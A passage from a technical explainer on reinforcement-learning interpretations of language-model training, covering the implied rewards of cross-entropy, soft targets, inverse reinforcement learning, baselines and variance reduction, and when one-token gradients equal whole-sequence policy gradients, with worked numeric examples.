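If the reward for matching the text were fixed at 1, training would push the model towards always picking A. The expected reward would be $\sum_a p(a \mid s)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is 0.5 if the model always picks A and 0.38 if it matches the text's frequencies. Dividing the reward by $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ prevents this, because the reward for A then falls as the model assigns A a higher probability.

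Cross-entropy thus fits a distribution, whereas maximising a fixed reward means finding the best token. Korbak (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, makes a related objection to describing language-model fine-tuning in general as reinforcement learning. Some fine-tuning objectives are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, and Korbak prefers to view such training as approximating a target distribution chosen in advance. The implied reward fits that view well, since it reproduces the cross-entropy gradient only by changing whenever the model does.

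The one-token gradient is still valid when a context has several possible continuations, so Wu and colleagues' premise is stronger than necessary. The correct token may vary from one occurrence of the context to the next, as long as the model's pick does not affect it. Training text meets this condition because it exists before the model picks anything. Langford and Zhang's definition of a contextual bandit allows the same variation.

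Long prefixes seldom repeat exactly, so most prefixes in a corpus have only one recorded next token. At such a prefix, $p$ is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest, and the gradient vanishes only as the model's probability for that token approaches 1. The model can still learn to spread its probability over plausible alternatives because the same parameters are also trained on similar prefixes with other next tokens.

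### Soft targets

Training can also supply the alternatives directly, by replacing the single correct token with a distribution over tokens, called a *soft target*. *SNCE* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that generate images as sequences of visual tokens. An encoder turns each part of an image into a vector, and a tokenizer replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the *codebook*. Neighbouring entries often produce similar-looking images, but cross-entropy treats every token except the nearest as equally wrong.

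SNCE gives each token $a$ a target probability $q(a)$ that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the original vector. Training then raises $\sum_a q(a) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Multiplying and dividing each term of the gradient by $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, as before, gives

$$r_{\text{SNCE}}(s, a) = \text{sg}\left(\frac{q(a)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\right),$$

and the gradient for each logit is $q(a) - \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Suppose B is a close neighbour of C, and the targets for A, B and C are 0, 0.3 and 0.7. With the model's probabilities at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the rewards are 0, 1.5 and 7, and the logit gradients are −0.7, 0.1 and 0.6. The logit of B now goes up, whereas ordinary cross-entropy lowers it by 0.2.

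This is the formula for a prefix with several continuations, except that $q$ replaces $p$. Li, Gu and colleagues point out that drawing a single correct token from $q$ at each step would give the same objective on average, but with more noise. *Label smoothing*, which mixes a uniform distribution into the target, has the same form. So does training a student model on a teacher's probabilities for given text.

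Soft targets help most when data are scarce relative to the vocabulary. In a small test, Li, Gu and colleagues drew 100 points from two overlapping clusters and assigned each to the nearest cell of a 50 × 50 grid, which gave a vocabulary of 2,500 tokens. Training with cross-entropy reproduced the 100 points but not the clusters they came from. Training with SNCE came closer to the clusters because its soft targets also gave probability to cells near each training point.

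They then trained image generators with a codebook of 131,072 entries on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. After 300 passes through the data, the score was 5.44 with cross-entropy and 3.42 with SNCE. A comparable model with a codebook of 16,384 entries scored 2.88, so SNCE recovered much of the quality lost with the larger codebook. The comparison is evidence for spreading the target over neighbours, but it does not test the reward formula, which is one of three interpretations in the paper and does not change the training procedure.

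### Supervised training as inverse reinforcement learning

A rival interpretation of cross-entropy treats the whole response as one episode. It uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of one such method, inverse soft-Q learning. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the connection to all next-token training, including pre-training.

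The method assigns each token a value $Q$, which is its own reward plus the value $V$ of the prefix it leads to:

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(s, b)},$$

where $s'$ is the prefix $s$ with the token $a$ added.

The method assumes that the expert cares about *entropy* as well as reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. $V(s)$ is the largest average total of future reward and entropy that any policy can reach from $s$, and the policy that reaches it is a softmax of $Q$. Therefore

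$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t).$$

A language model also applies a softmax to its logits, so the logits can serve as $Q$. The method then looks for the $Q$ under which the example responses do best compared with what any policy could achieve:

$$J^*(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(Q(s_t, x_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(s_1)\Big].$$

Each term of the sum is the reward of one token in the example, and $V(s_1)$ is the best attainable total for the prompt. Replacing $Q(s_t, x_t)$ with $\log \pi(x_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t)$ turns the expression in brackets into

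$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(x_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(x_t \mid s_t).$$

In the second sum, the values cancel between neighbouring terms, leaving $V(s_1)$ minus the value after the final token, which is zero because the response has ended. $V(s_1)$ cancels too, so only the log-probability of the example response remains, and maximising $J^*$ is the same as minimising cross-entropy. The objectives themselves are equal here, while the one-token identity equates only their gradients.

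The proof requires a discount factor of 1 and no additional penalty on the reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists two further assumptions, that the training data come from a nearly optimal expert and that each token determines the next prefix exactly. Text generation satisfies the second assumption, but the first is much harder to defend if the corpus contains errors or its writers had different aims.

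### Do logits carry the value of later tokens?

If a logit equals $Q$, it includes the value of everything that may follow. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by establishing a one-to-one correspondence between next-token models and *energy-based models*. An energy-based model gives each complete sequence a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The paper shows how to convert each kind of model into the other using a special case of the equations for $Q$ and $V$.

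Suppose a language has four possible responses, AA, AB, BA and BB, and the exponentials of their scores are 6, 1, 2 and 1. The first token must be A with probability 7/10, because the responses that start with A account for 7 of the total of 10. Logits of $\log 7$ for A and $\log 3$ for B produce this probability. Each is the log of the summed exponentials for the responses that start with that token. If the whole score arrives as a reward for the second token, the first token receives no reward, and its logit consists entirely of the value of later rewards.

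The same probabilities also fit a reward with no later value, in which each token's reward is its own log-probability. The exponentials of these rewards sum to 1 at every prefix, so $V = \log 1 = 0$ everywhere. Every response's total reward is $\log 10$ lower than before, so the ranking of responses does not change.

Both accounts work because adding a constant to all the logits at one prefix changes $V$ but leaves the probabilities there unchanged. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it cannot determine how much of a logit is immediate reward and how much is later value. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even knowing the expert's policy completely would not reveal the true reward. They therefore analyse how well the recovered reward compares two responses to the same prompt, not how close it is to the true reward.

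### Two rewards for one gradient

The one-token and inverse-reinforcement-learning readings are compatible because they use "reward" for different things. The implied reward in the one-token reading describes a training step. If C has probability 0.1, the reward for generating C is 10 if the text continues with C and 0 otherwise. The recovered reward in the inverse-reinforcement-learning reading describes what the model has learned. In its simplest form, it is C's log-probability, about −2.3, whether or not the text continues with C. As C becomes more likely, the implied reward for a match falls towards 1 and the recovered reward rises towards 0.

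The one-token reading needs a given prefix, a softmax and a stop-gradient. It assumes nothing about why a writer chose a word, so it applies equally to good and bad training data. Inverse reinforcement learning also provides a reward that might be useful for judging new responses, but it depends on the assumption about the expert. Cross-entropy produces the same updates under both readings, so observing training cannot show which is more useful.

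Li, Vu and colleagues tested the recovered reward by training on it. Raw log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short responses. To avoid this, they subtracted from each token's log-probability the value that a half-trained version of the same model gave it. In one example, a worked answer to a question about overtime pay multiplied by 2.2 when the correct factor was 1.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. Reinforcement learning with these rewards improved on ordinary fine-tuning for four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, across four tests of instruction-following.

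The fine-tuned model's probabilities therefore contain useful information about individual tokens. The improvement is weaker evidence for the theory. If the reward were the fine-tuned model's log-probability and training also rewarded entropy, as the theory assumes, the best policy would be the fine-tuned model unchanged. So the gains depend on leaving out the entropy term and subtracting the half-trained model's log-probabilities, neither of which follows from the equivalence with cross-entropy.

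## Baselines: what may be subtracted from a token's reward

The logit gradient depends on each token's reward minus the average reward. When researchers train on sampled tokens, they often explicitly subtract a *baseline* $b(s)$ from the reward to reduce noise, so the update uses $r(s,a) - b(s)$ in place of $r(s,a)$. The baseline may depend on the prefix but not on the sampled token.

### Why the average update stays the same

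For a fixed prefix, the average of the new update splits into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(s,a) - b(s))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]
&= \nabla_\theta J_t(\theta \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] \\
&= \nabla_\theta J_t(\theta \mid s) - b(s)\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] \\
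&= \nabla_\theta J_t(\theta \mid s).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line takes $b(s)$ out of the average because it is the same number for every token. The remaining factor is the average score under the policy, which is zero.

The proof does not require the baseline to be accurate. A wildly wrong guess at the reward leaves the average update unchanged, though it may make single updates noisier. *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) treats the baseline as a *control variate*, a quantity with a known average, here zero, that statisticians subtract from a noisy estimate in the hope that the fluctuations in the two partly cancel.

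In Van Roy's example of learning without a baseline, two actions give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.96 and 0.94, and 0 otherwise. Almost every draw therefore raises the score of whichever action the program picked, so learning is erratic. Subtracting the running average of past rewards makes the program settle reliably on the better action.

A baseline may also depend on $\theta$, as the average reward does. The program must then apply a stop-gradient to it, because the derivative in the proof applies only to the log-probability.

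### When the baseline depends on the sampled token

If $b$ varies with the token, it can't leave the average in the second line. The subtracted part becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \sum_a b(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

which is the one-token gradient for a reward of $b(s,a)$ and is generally not zero. Subtracting $b(s,a)$ therefore amounts to training on a different reward. In the extreme case $b(s,a) = r(s,a)$, nothing is left to learn from.

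A milder version of this error is common in practice. Suppose a program draws $N$ tokens independently at one prefix and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The baseline then depends slightly on each token, because it includes that token's own reward. The other $N-1$ rewards don't affect the average update, but the token's own reward subtracts $1/N$ of the gradient. The average update therefore has the correct direction but only $(1 - 1/N)$ times the correct size, or three quarters with four draws. Leaving each token's own reward out of its baseline removes the shrinkage, and so does dividing the summed updates by $N-1$ instead of $N$. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) divides by one less than the group size for groups of whole responses.

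### When the tokens come from another distribution

The proof also requires that the tokens come from the distribution that the program differentiates. With tokens from another distribution $\mu$, such as an older version of the model, the average score for the logit of token $v$ is $\mu(v \mid s) - \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$ instead of zero. Subtracting $b(s)$ therefore adds

$$-b(s)\,\big(\mu(v \mid s) - \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\big)$$

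to the average logit update. This is $-b(s)$ times the cross-entropy update for imitating $\mu$. A positive baseline pushes the model away from the distribution that produced the samples, and a negative one pulls it closer.

For example, let the current probabilities of A, B and C be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, as before, and the older model's be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A baseline of 1 adds (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) to the average update, whatever the rewards are.

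Training text is the extreme case. If every token in the text counts as a draw with an advantage of 1, as in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, subtracting 1 would cancel the whole update. Cross-entropy can also be described as training on tokens drawn from the model, each with an implied reward. This description gives the same gradient, but subtracting 1 from the implied reward changes nothing on average because the tokens come from the model.

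The remedy is to multiply the entire difference $r(s,a) - b(s)$ by the ratio $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$, which *SWE-OPD* uses as its correction. Weighting only the reward would leave the baseline's contribution in place.

Some researchers use this side effect deliberately. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a negative baseline that offsets negative rewards works by keeping the model close to the sampling distribution. Cao and colleagues show that, in an update for whole responses, setting the baseline a constant $\delta$ below the group's mean adds $\delta$ times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the sampled responses. In their theory, which also assumes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, this shift guards against overrating responses that the data barely cover. With the shift, the trained model is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy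 that the data cover well, whereas the guarantee without it requires data that cover every policy the model could learn. The baseline in this setting is part of the training objective, so it affects what the model learns.

### Value and advantage after one token

The most common baseline is the *value* of the prefix, the average return a policy obtains from there onwards. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, defines it for long episodes as the average of all rewards from step $t$ to the end. A one-token episode has only one reward, so the value reduces to

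$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(s,a)\big] = \bar r,$$

and the *advantage* of a token is its reward minus this average:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \bar r.$$

Unlike the $V$ in the inverse-reinforcement-learning reading, this value includes neither entropy nor anything that follows the token.

The average implied reward of cross-entropy is always 1, so every wrong token has an advantage of −1 and the correct one has an advantage of $1/\pi_\theta(x \mid s) - 1$, which is 9 for C. Rewards of 0, 0 and 10 give the same average update as rewards of −1, −1 and 9, because they differ by 1 for all three tokens.

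Cross-entropy can be described equally well as giving wrong tokens zero reward or negative reward, because only the differences between rewards at the same prefix affect the average update.

This equivalence requires lowering the correct token's reward as well. If a program changes the wrong tokens' rewards from 0 to −1 but keeps the correct token's at 10, the difference between the correct and wrong rewards grows from 10 to 11. The average update becomes (−0.77, −0.22, 0.99), which is 10% larger in the same direction. An equal penalty for all wrong tokens has the same effect as a larger reward for the correct one. To change the direction of the logit update at a prefix, the penalties must differ between wrong tokens.

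### How much noise a baseline removes

Single updates do depend on the baseline. Without one, only a draw of C changes the logits in the example, but with a baseline of 1 every draw does.

A convenient measure of the noise is the variance of the one-draw estimate, summed over the three logits. It equals the average squared length of the estimate minus the squared length of the exact gradient. Each estimate is a score multiplied by $r(a) - b$, so the calculation needs the squared length of each token's score. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, give a formula for it:

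$$w(a) = 1 - 2\pi(a) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2.$$

The squared probabilities add up to 0.54, so $w$ is 0.14 for A, 1.14 for B and 1.34 for C. The exact gradient, (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), also has a squared length of 1.34. Without a baseline, only C contributes, and the total variance is

$$0.1 \times 10^2 \times 1.34 - 1.34 = 12.06.$$

With a baseline of 1, it is

$$0.7 \times 1 \times 0.14 + 0.2 \times 1 \times 1.14 + 0.1 \times 9^2 \times 1.34 - 1.34 = 9.84.$$

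The value is not the best choice, however. Greensmith and colleagues derive the baseline that minimises the variance. For a one-token episode it is

$$b^*(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[w(a)\, r(s,a)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[w(a)\big]},$$

an average of the rewards in which tokens with longer scores count for more. In the example it is 1.34/0.46, or about 2.91, and the variance falls to 8.16.

| Baseline | Update if A is drawn | Update if B is drawn | Update if C is drawn | Total variance |
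|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−7, −2, 9) | 12.06 |
| 1 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) | (−6.3, −1.8, 8.1) | 9.84 |
| 2.91 | (−0.87, 0.58, 0.29) | (2.04, −2.33, 0.29) | (−4.96, −1.42, 6.38) | 8.16 |

Weighted by the probabilities of the three draws, each row averages to (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), apart from rounding.

Greensmith and colleagues also show that with a baseline $b$, the variance exceeds its minimum by $\mathbb{E}[w(a)]\,(b - b^*)^2$, which here is $0.46\,(b - 2.91)^2$. Any baseline between 0 and about 5.8 therefore reduces the variance compared with using no baseline, and any baseline outside that range increases it. A baseline of 10, the reward of the correct token, would raise the variance to 31.26.

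The average reward is a good baseline when the size of the score is nearly unrelated to the reward. In the example they are closely related, because the only rewarded token, C, is the least likely and has the largest score. Even the best baseline removes only about a third of the variance, since C comes up in one draw out of ten. With that baseline, about 68 draws give an estimate as precise as 100 draws without one.

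These figures are for the logits. The best baseline for the network's parameters depends on the length of each token's parameter gradient, which takes a separate backward pass per token to compute. Li, Xu and colleagues use $w(a)$ instead because it takes little compute. Their baseline for long episodes weights each response by the sum of $w$ over its tokens so far. With this baseline, training with four responses per prompt matched the performance of training with 32, which suggests that the choice of baseline can matter a great deal when rewards are noisy and responses are long.

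### When no baseline is needed

When the gradient is computed as an exact sum over the vocabulary, there is no sampling variance for a baseline to reduce. Subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ would only change the gradient by $b(s)$ times the sum of all the probabilities' gradients, which is zero. A baseline has no effect in ordinary cross-entropy training either, so its advantages of −1 and 9 are only an interpretation of the update, and the training code never computes them.

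The exact sum can still be computationally demanding, and Oh, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KL for a KL*, found a case in which sampling with a baseline is more efficient. They train a student model on text it generates. The reward for each token is the log of the teacher's probability for it minus the log of the student's. Both models' probabilities are already available, so computing the average reward at each prefix requires no further pass through either network. The demanding step is sending gradients back through every entry of a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. Their method sends gradients back only for the sampled token and uses the exact average reward as the baseline.

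In 1.7-billion-parameter models, the baselines tested reduced gradient variance by 45–74%. Average accuracy on mathematics problems was 29.8% without a baseline, 33.1% with the exact average, and 33.0% with the full sum. In 4-billion-parameter models, the method cut the time per training step by up to 57.7% compared with the full sum.

Oh and colleagues also tried computing the average from only the student's 20 most likely tokens. Accuracy was 33.0% when they used this approximation as the baseline and 30.2% when they used it in the training loss. Approximating the baseline cannot bias the update, but approximating the loss changes its gradient. The approximate baseline even gave lower variance than the exact average, which is possible because the average reward is not the baseline that minimises variance.

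### A discount factor is not a baseline

In long episodes, researchers also reduce noise with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which gives later rewards less weight. Zhang distinguishes this from subtracting a baseline, which doesn't change the average update because the baseline is the same for every token the model could have picked. Discounting generally does change the average update, because it scales down rewards that may depend on the token.

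Suppose the model is equally likely to pick A or B. A earns only an immediate reward of 1, and B earns only a later reward of 2. With $\gamma = 0$, the gradient for A's logit is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. With $\gamma = 1$, the totals are 1 and 2, and the gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the totals are equal and the gradient is zero. Subtracting a baseline would not change any of these gradients.

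Discounting may still be worthwhile. Zhang suggests it for cases where a teacher's scores become less reliable further into a response. But unlike a baseline, it changes the direction of training to reduce noise.

Ignoring later rewards is harmless when the average later reward is the same for every token that could be chosen. If A and B both led to an average later reward of 2, their totals would be 3 and 2, and the gradient for A's logit would be 0.5 × (3 − 2.5) = 0.25, the same as with $\gamma = 0$. The later reward then acts as a baseline. Greensmith and colleagues work through such a case, a bandit in which the current action does not affect later rounds, and find that the gradient is the same for every discount factor.

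A function of the current prefix alone can replace the average later reward only if that average is equal for every token the model could pick at that prefix. Being able to predict the average, or even compute it exactly, is not enough. In text generation, the chosen token becomes part of the next prefix, so the average later reward usually varies with the choice.

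## When one-token gradients equal the whole-sequence gradient

One-token training ignores a token's effect on later rewards. We can see the effect of this omission by splitting the gradient of the whole-sequence objective $J(\theta)$ into one part per token and comparing each part with the one-token gradient at the same prefix.

Suppose a model generates responses of exactly two tokens, each either A or B, and gives both a probability of 0.5 at every prefix. The first token gets a reward of 1 if it is A and 0 if it is B. If the first token is A, the second gets a reward of 0. If the first token is B, the second gets a reward of 4 if it is A and 2 if it is B.

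| Response | Probability | First reward | Second reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AB | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The average return is 2, and the best response is BA.

### Why earlier rewards drop out

Applied to whole responses, the log-derivative identity gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

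where $R(\tau)$ is the return of the response. This formula multiplies each token's score by every reward in the response, including rewards that the model had already earned before it chose that token.

Take the reward at step $k$ and the score at a later step $t$. The prefix $s_t$ contains both the prefix $s_k$ and the token $a_k$, so once $s_t$ is given, the earlier reward is a fixed number. It therefore factors out of the average over $a_t$:

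$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_k, a_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\Big[r(s_k, a_k)\, \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]\Big] = 0.$$

An earlier reward thus behaves like a baseline, and removing it does not change the average update. What remains is the *return-to-go* form of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad G_t = r(s_t, a_t) + \dots + r(s_T, a_T).$$

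Later rewards do not drop out, because they can depend on $a_t$. OpenAI's *Extra Material* compares this to someone who chooses each morning, with even odds, between a jog and going to work early. Knowing what happened before the choice doesn't change the odds, but learning that the person went to work early reveals what they chose. In the A/B example, a second reward of 4 occurs only if the first token was B. Given that reward, the first token's score for the logit of A is always −0.5, so its average is −0.5, not zero.

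Removing earlier rewards usually makes single updates less noisy. If the first token is A, the return is 1 whatever the second token is. An update based on the full return would still move the second token's logits by 0.5, in a direction that depends on which token is drawn, while an update based on the return-to-go would not move them. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) corrects Jang's earlier suggestion that treating each token as a separate step gives noisier updates than treating the whole response as one action. Separate steps give less noisy updates when there are rewards along the way, but if the only reward comes at the end, the two estimates are identical, because $G_t$ is then the full return at every step.

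### What the one-token gradient leaves out

The return-to-go is the immediate reward plus the return-to-go from the next prefix. Given that prefix, the average of $G_{t+1}$ is the prefix's value $V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$, which is zero after the last token. With $\psi_t$ as shorthand for the score of the token at step $t$, this gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \psi_t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} \psi_t\, V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})\Big].$$

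The first sum contains the one-token gradients, averaged over the prefixes the model reaches. One-token training discards the second sum, which Zhang writes as each token's score times every later reward. The second sum's average is generally not zero, because the chosen token affects what follows.

The same split appears in the logit gradient. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the formula from one-token episodes, a token's probability times the difference from the average, with the token's advantage in place of its immediate reward. Write $V(s,v)$ for the value of the prefix that results from adding token $v$ to $s$, and $\bar V$ for its average over the model's choices. The contribution of prefix $s$ to the gradient for the logit of $v$ is then

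$$\pi(v)\big(r(v) - \bar r\big) + \pi(v)\big(V(s,v) - \bar V\big),$$

weighted by the probability of reaching $s$. For the first token in the example, that probability is 1. The value is 0 after A and 3 after B, with an average of 1.5. The gradient for the logit of A is

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) + 0.5 \times (0 - 1.5) = 0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5.$$

Differentiating the average return directly gives the same answer. If $p$ is the probability that the first token is A, the average return is $p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p$. Raising the logit of A raises $p$ at a rate of 0.25, so the average return changes at a rate of −0.5.

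The one-token gradient of +0.25 therefore has the wrong sign. If training can adjust the logits at each prefix independently, repeated one-token updates make the model pick A first almost every time. The average return falls from 2 to 1, although the best response would earn 4.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, describe the missing part as the effect of $\theta$ on which prefixes the model visits. They study students trained to match a teacher's probabilities, but the same reasoning applies to any local reward. Let $d_\theta(s)$ be the probability that a response passes through prefix $s$. The whole-sequence objective is the sum of the one-token objectives weighted by these probabilities, and the product rule splits its gradient in two:

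$$J(\theta) = \sum_s d_\theta(s)\, J_t(\theta \mid s), \qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d_\theta(s)\, \nabla_\theta J_t(\theta \mid s) + \sum_s J_t(\theta \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta d_\theta(s).$$

In the example, raising the first-token logit of A lowers the probability of reaching prefix B at a rate of 0.25. The average reward there is 3, so the expected reward from B falls at a rate of 0.75, the same as before. The weighted one-token objectives thus add up to $J(\theta)$ exactly, but their gradients do not add up to $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ because the one-token calculation treats the weights $d_\theta(s)$ as constants.

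### The local-reward condition

According to Wu and colleagues, the gradient of their one-token objective stays consistent with the return-to-go formula only if the reward is local, meaning that it depends "solely on the immediate state-action pair".

A one-token episode is well defined only if this condition holds. The episode ends once the model picks its token, so a reward that depends on later tokens, such as a score for the finished text, has no value yet. Unit tests, for example, run a program and check its output, so they can't be used to score the first line of a function before the rest is written. Jang mentions passing unit tests, being helpful and giving a valid solution as properties that a grader can often judge only once the response is complete.

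Rewards that depend on earlier tokens don't cause this problem, because the prefix contains all of those tokens, so the prefix and the chosen token together determine the reward. For example, a reward can penalise repeating a word from three sentences ago, or favour closing an open bracket.

The condition rules out rewarding an earlier token according to the finished text, but it does not ensure that the token gets credit for what it leads to. If the end-of-sequence token carries the entire score, as in Han and Hu's formulation, even a unit test result is a local reward, because the prefix plus that token is the complete response. Every earlier token has a reward of zero, which is also local. The one-token gradient is then zero except at prefixes where the model might end its response, so training could teach the model when to stop writing a program, but not how to write one.

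In the A/B example, too, the prefix and the token determine every reward, but the two gradients have opposite signs. A one-token episode therefore needs a local reward for its reward to be fixed, but a local reward doesn't guarantee that the episode's gradient matches the whole-sequence gradient.

The reward at step 5 can depend only on $s_5$ and $a_5$, but the prefix $s_5$ contains $a_1$, so the reward can also depend on the first token. Because the prefix stores the history, it is harmless for a reward to depend on earlier tokens, but those tokens should then receive part of the credit for it.

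The penalty for drifting from a reference model shows the same gap. For each chosen token, the penalty is the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's. When a program treats this log-ratio as a constant, it is a local reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares two ways of differentiating the penalty. The whole-sequence gradient weights each token's score by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones, while the token-level gradient uses only the token's own log-ratio. The token-level gradient therefore doesn't penalize a token for leading the model into text where it drifts far from the reference model.

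### When the dropped part is zero

If training can adjust every logit at a prefix independently, the two gradients are equal there exactly when the dropped part of the logit formula, $\pi(v)(V(s,v) - \bar V)$, is zero for every token $v$. This requires the average future reward, $V(s,v)$, to be the same whichever token is chosen.

In a real network, prefixes share parameters, so the dropped parts at different prefixes might also cancel by coincidence, but the next update could end that. Future value is reliably independent of the choice in three situations: nothing follows the token, something other than the model decides what follows, or all choices are equally good for the future.

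**The episode ends after the token.** Some tasks consist of one token, such as answering a multiple-choice question with a single letter. If the A/B task stopped after the first token, the average return would be $p$ and both gradients would be 0.25. Ming and colleagues derive the one-token gradient by taking the formula for a long response and setting the length to one, which makes the sums over steps "collapse" to a single term. This is correct for a one-token response, but it does not imply that a thousand such gradients add up to the gradient for a thousand-token response.

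Setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0 also removes future rewards, but the effect depends on where discounting starts. If it starts at the beginning of the response, the reward at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^{t-1}$, so with $\gamma = 0$ only the first token's reward counts. One-token training instead starts again at each position, so each token is credited with its own immediate reward but not with later ones.

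When the model generates the prefixes, the resulting update is in general not the gradient of any objective, as Zucchet and Linderman point out. The example is small enough to check this. Let $q$ be the probability of A as the second token after B. The one-token updates are

$$p(1-p) \quad \text{for A's logit at the first position}, \qquad 2(1-p)\,q(1-q) \quad \text{for A's logit after B}.$$

The factor $1-p$ is the probability that the model reaches prefix B. The two expressions cannot be slopes of the same function. If they were, changing the second logit would affect the first slope exactly as much as changing the first logit affects the second slope. Changing the second logit has no effect on the first expression, which does not contain $q$, but changing the first logit does affect the second expression, which contains $p$. Training can still converge, and here it converges to A, but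 guarantees about gradient ascent on a fixed objective no longer apply.

**The next prefix does not depend on the choice.** Suppose a training text begins with B, so the second prefix is B whichever token the model picks first. The average second reward is then always 3. The totals are 4 for A and 3 for B, and the gradient for A's logit is $0.5 \times (4 - 3.5) = 0.25$, the same as in the one-token calculation.

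This works for a text of any length. The prefixes $s_1, \dots, s_T$ are constants, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta J_t(\theta \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t(\theta \mid s_t).$$

With teacher forcing, the one-token gradients in ordinary cross-entropy training add up exactly to the whole-sequence gradient, with no discounting and no assumption about future value. However, the implied reward has to be recomputed and held constant at each step.

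The sum on the right differs from the whole-sequence objective. It measures how well the model chooses at the prefixes of the text, but not whether the model would reach those prefixes by itself. In the example, training on the given prefix B teaches the model to pick A first, because A has the higher immediate reward. When the model generates on its own, A leads to a prefix with no further reward, and the return is 1. The gradient is exact for an objective that ignores how the first choice affects later rewards.

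**Every choice has the same future value.** The future reward then acts as a baseline. In the example, if every second token after A earned 3, which is the average reward after B, both gradients would be 0.25. Individual rewards can still differ, as they do after B.

This equality can disappear during training. Suppose the model learns to prefer the better second token after B and now earns the reward of 4 with probability 0.6. The value after B rises to 3.2, and with the first choice still at even odds, the whole-sequence gradient for A's logit falls to 0.2. The one-token gradient stays at 0.25. For the gradients to match throughout a long training run, the values must stay equal as the model changes, which is plausible only if the token has no bearing on the rest of the task.

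The one-token gradient can be good enough even when it only approximates the whole-sequence gradient. Let $g$ be the value after B minus the value after A. With two equally likely tokens and immediate rewards of 1 and 0, the whole-sequence gradient for A's logit is $0.25\,(1 - g)$. When $g = 0.5$, the one-token gradient has the correct sign but is twice as large as the whole-sequence gradient. The two gradients have opposite signs when $g$ exceeds 1, the difference between the immediate rewards, as in the original example, where $g = 3$. In a two-token choice, the one-token gradient has the correct sign if the tokens' immediate rewards differ by more than the values after them do.

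### The policy gradient theorem as a sum of one-token problems

There is a fourth way to make the gradients agree, and it works for any task. Instead of requiring the future to be irrelevant, it puts the future into the reward. Define the *expected return* of a token as its immediate reward plus the value of the prefix it leads to:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^{\pi}(s').$$

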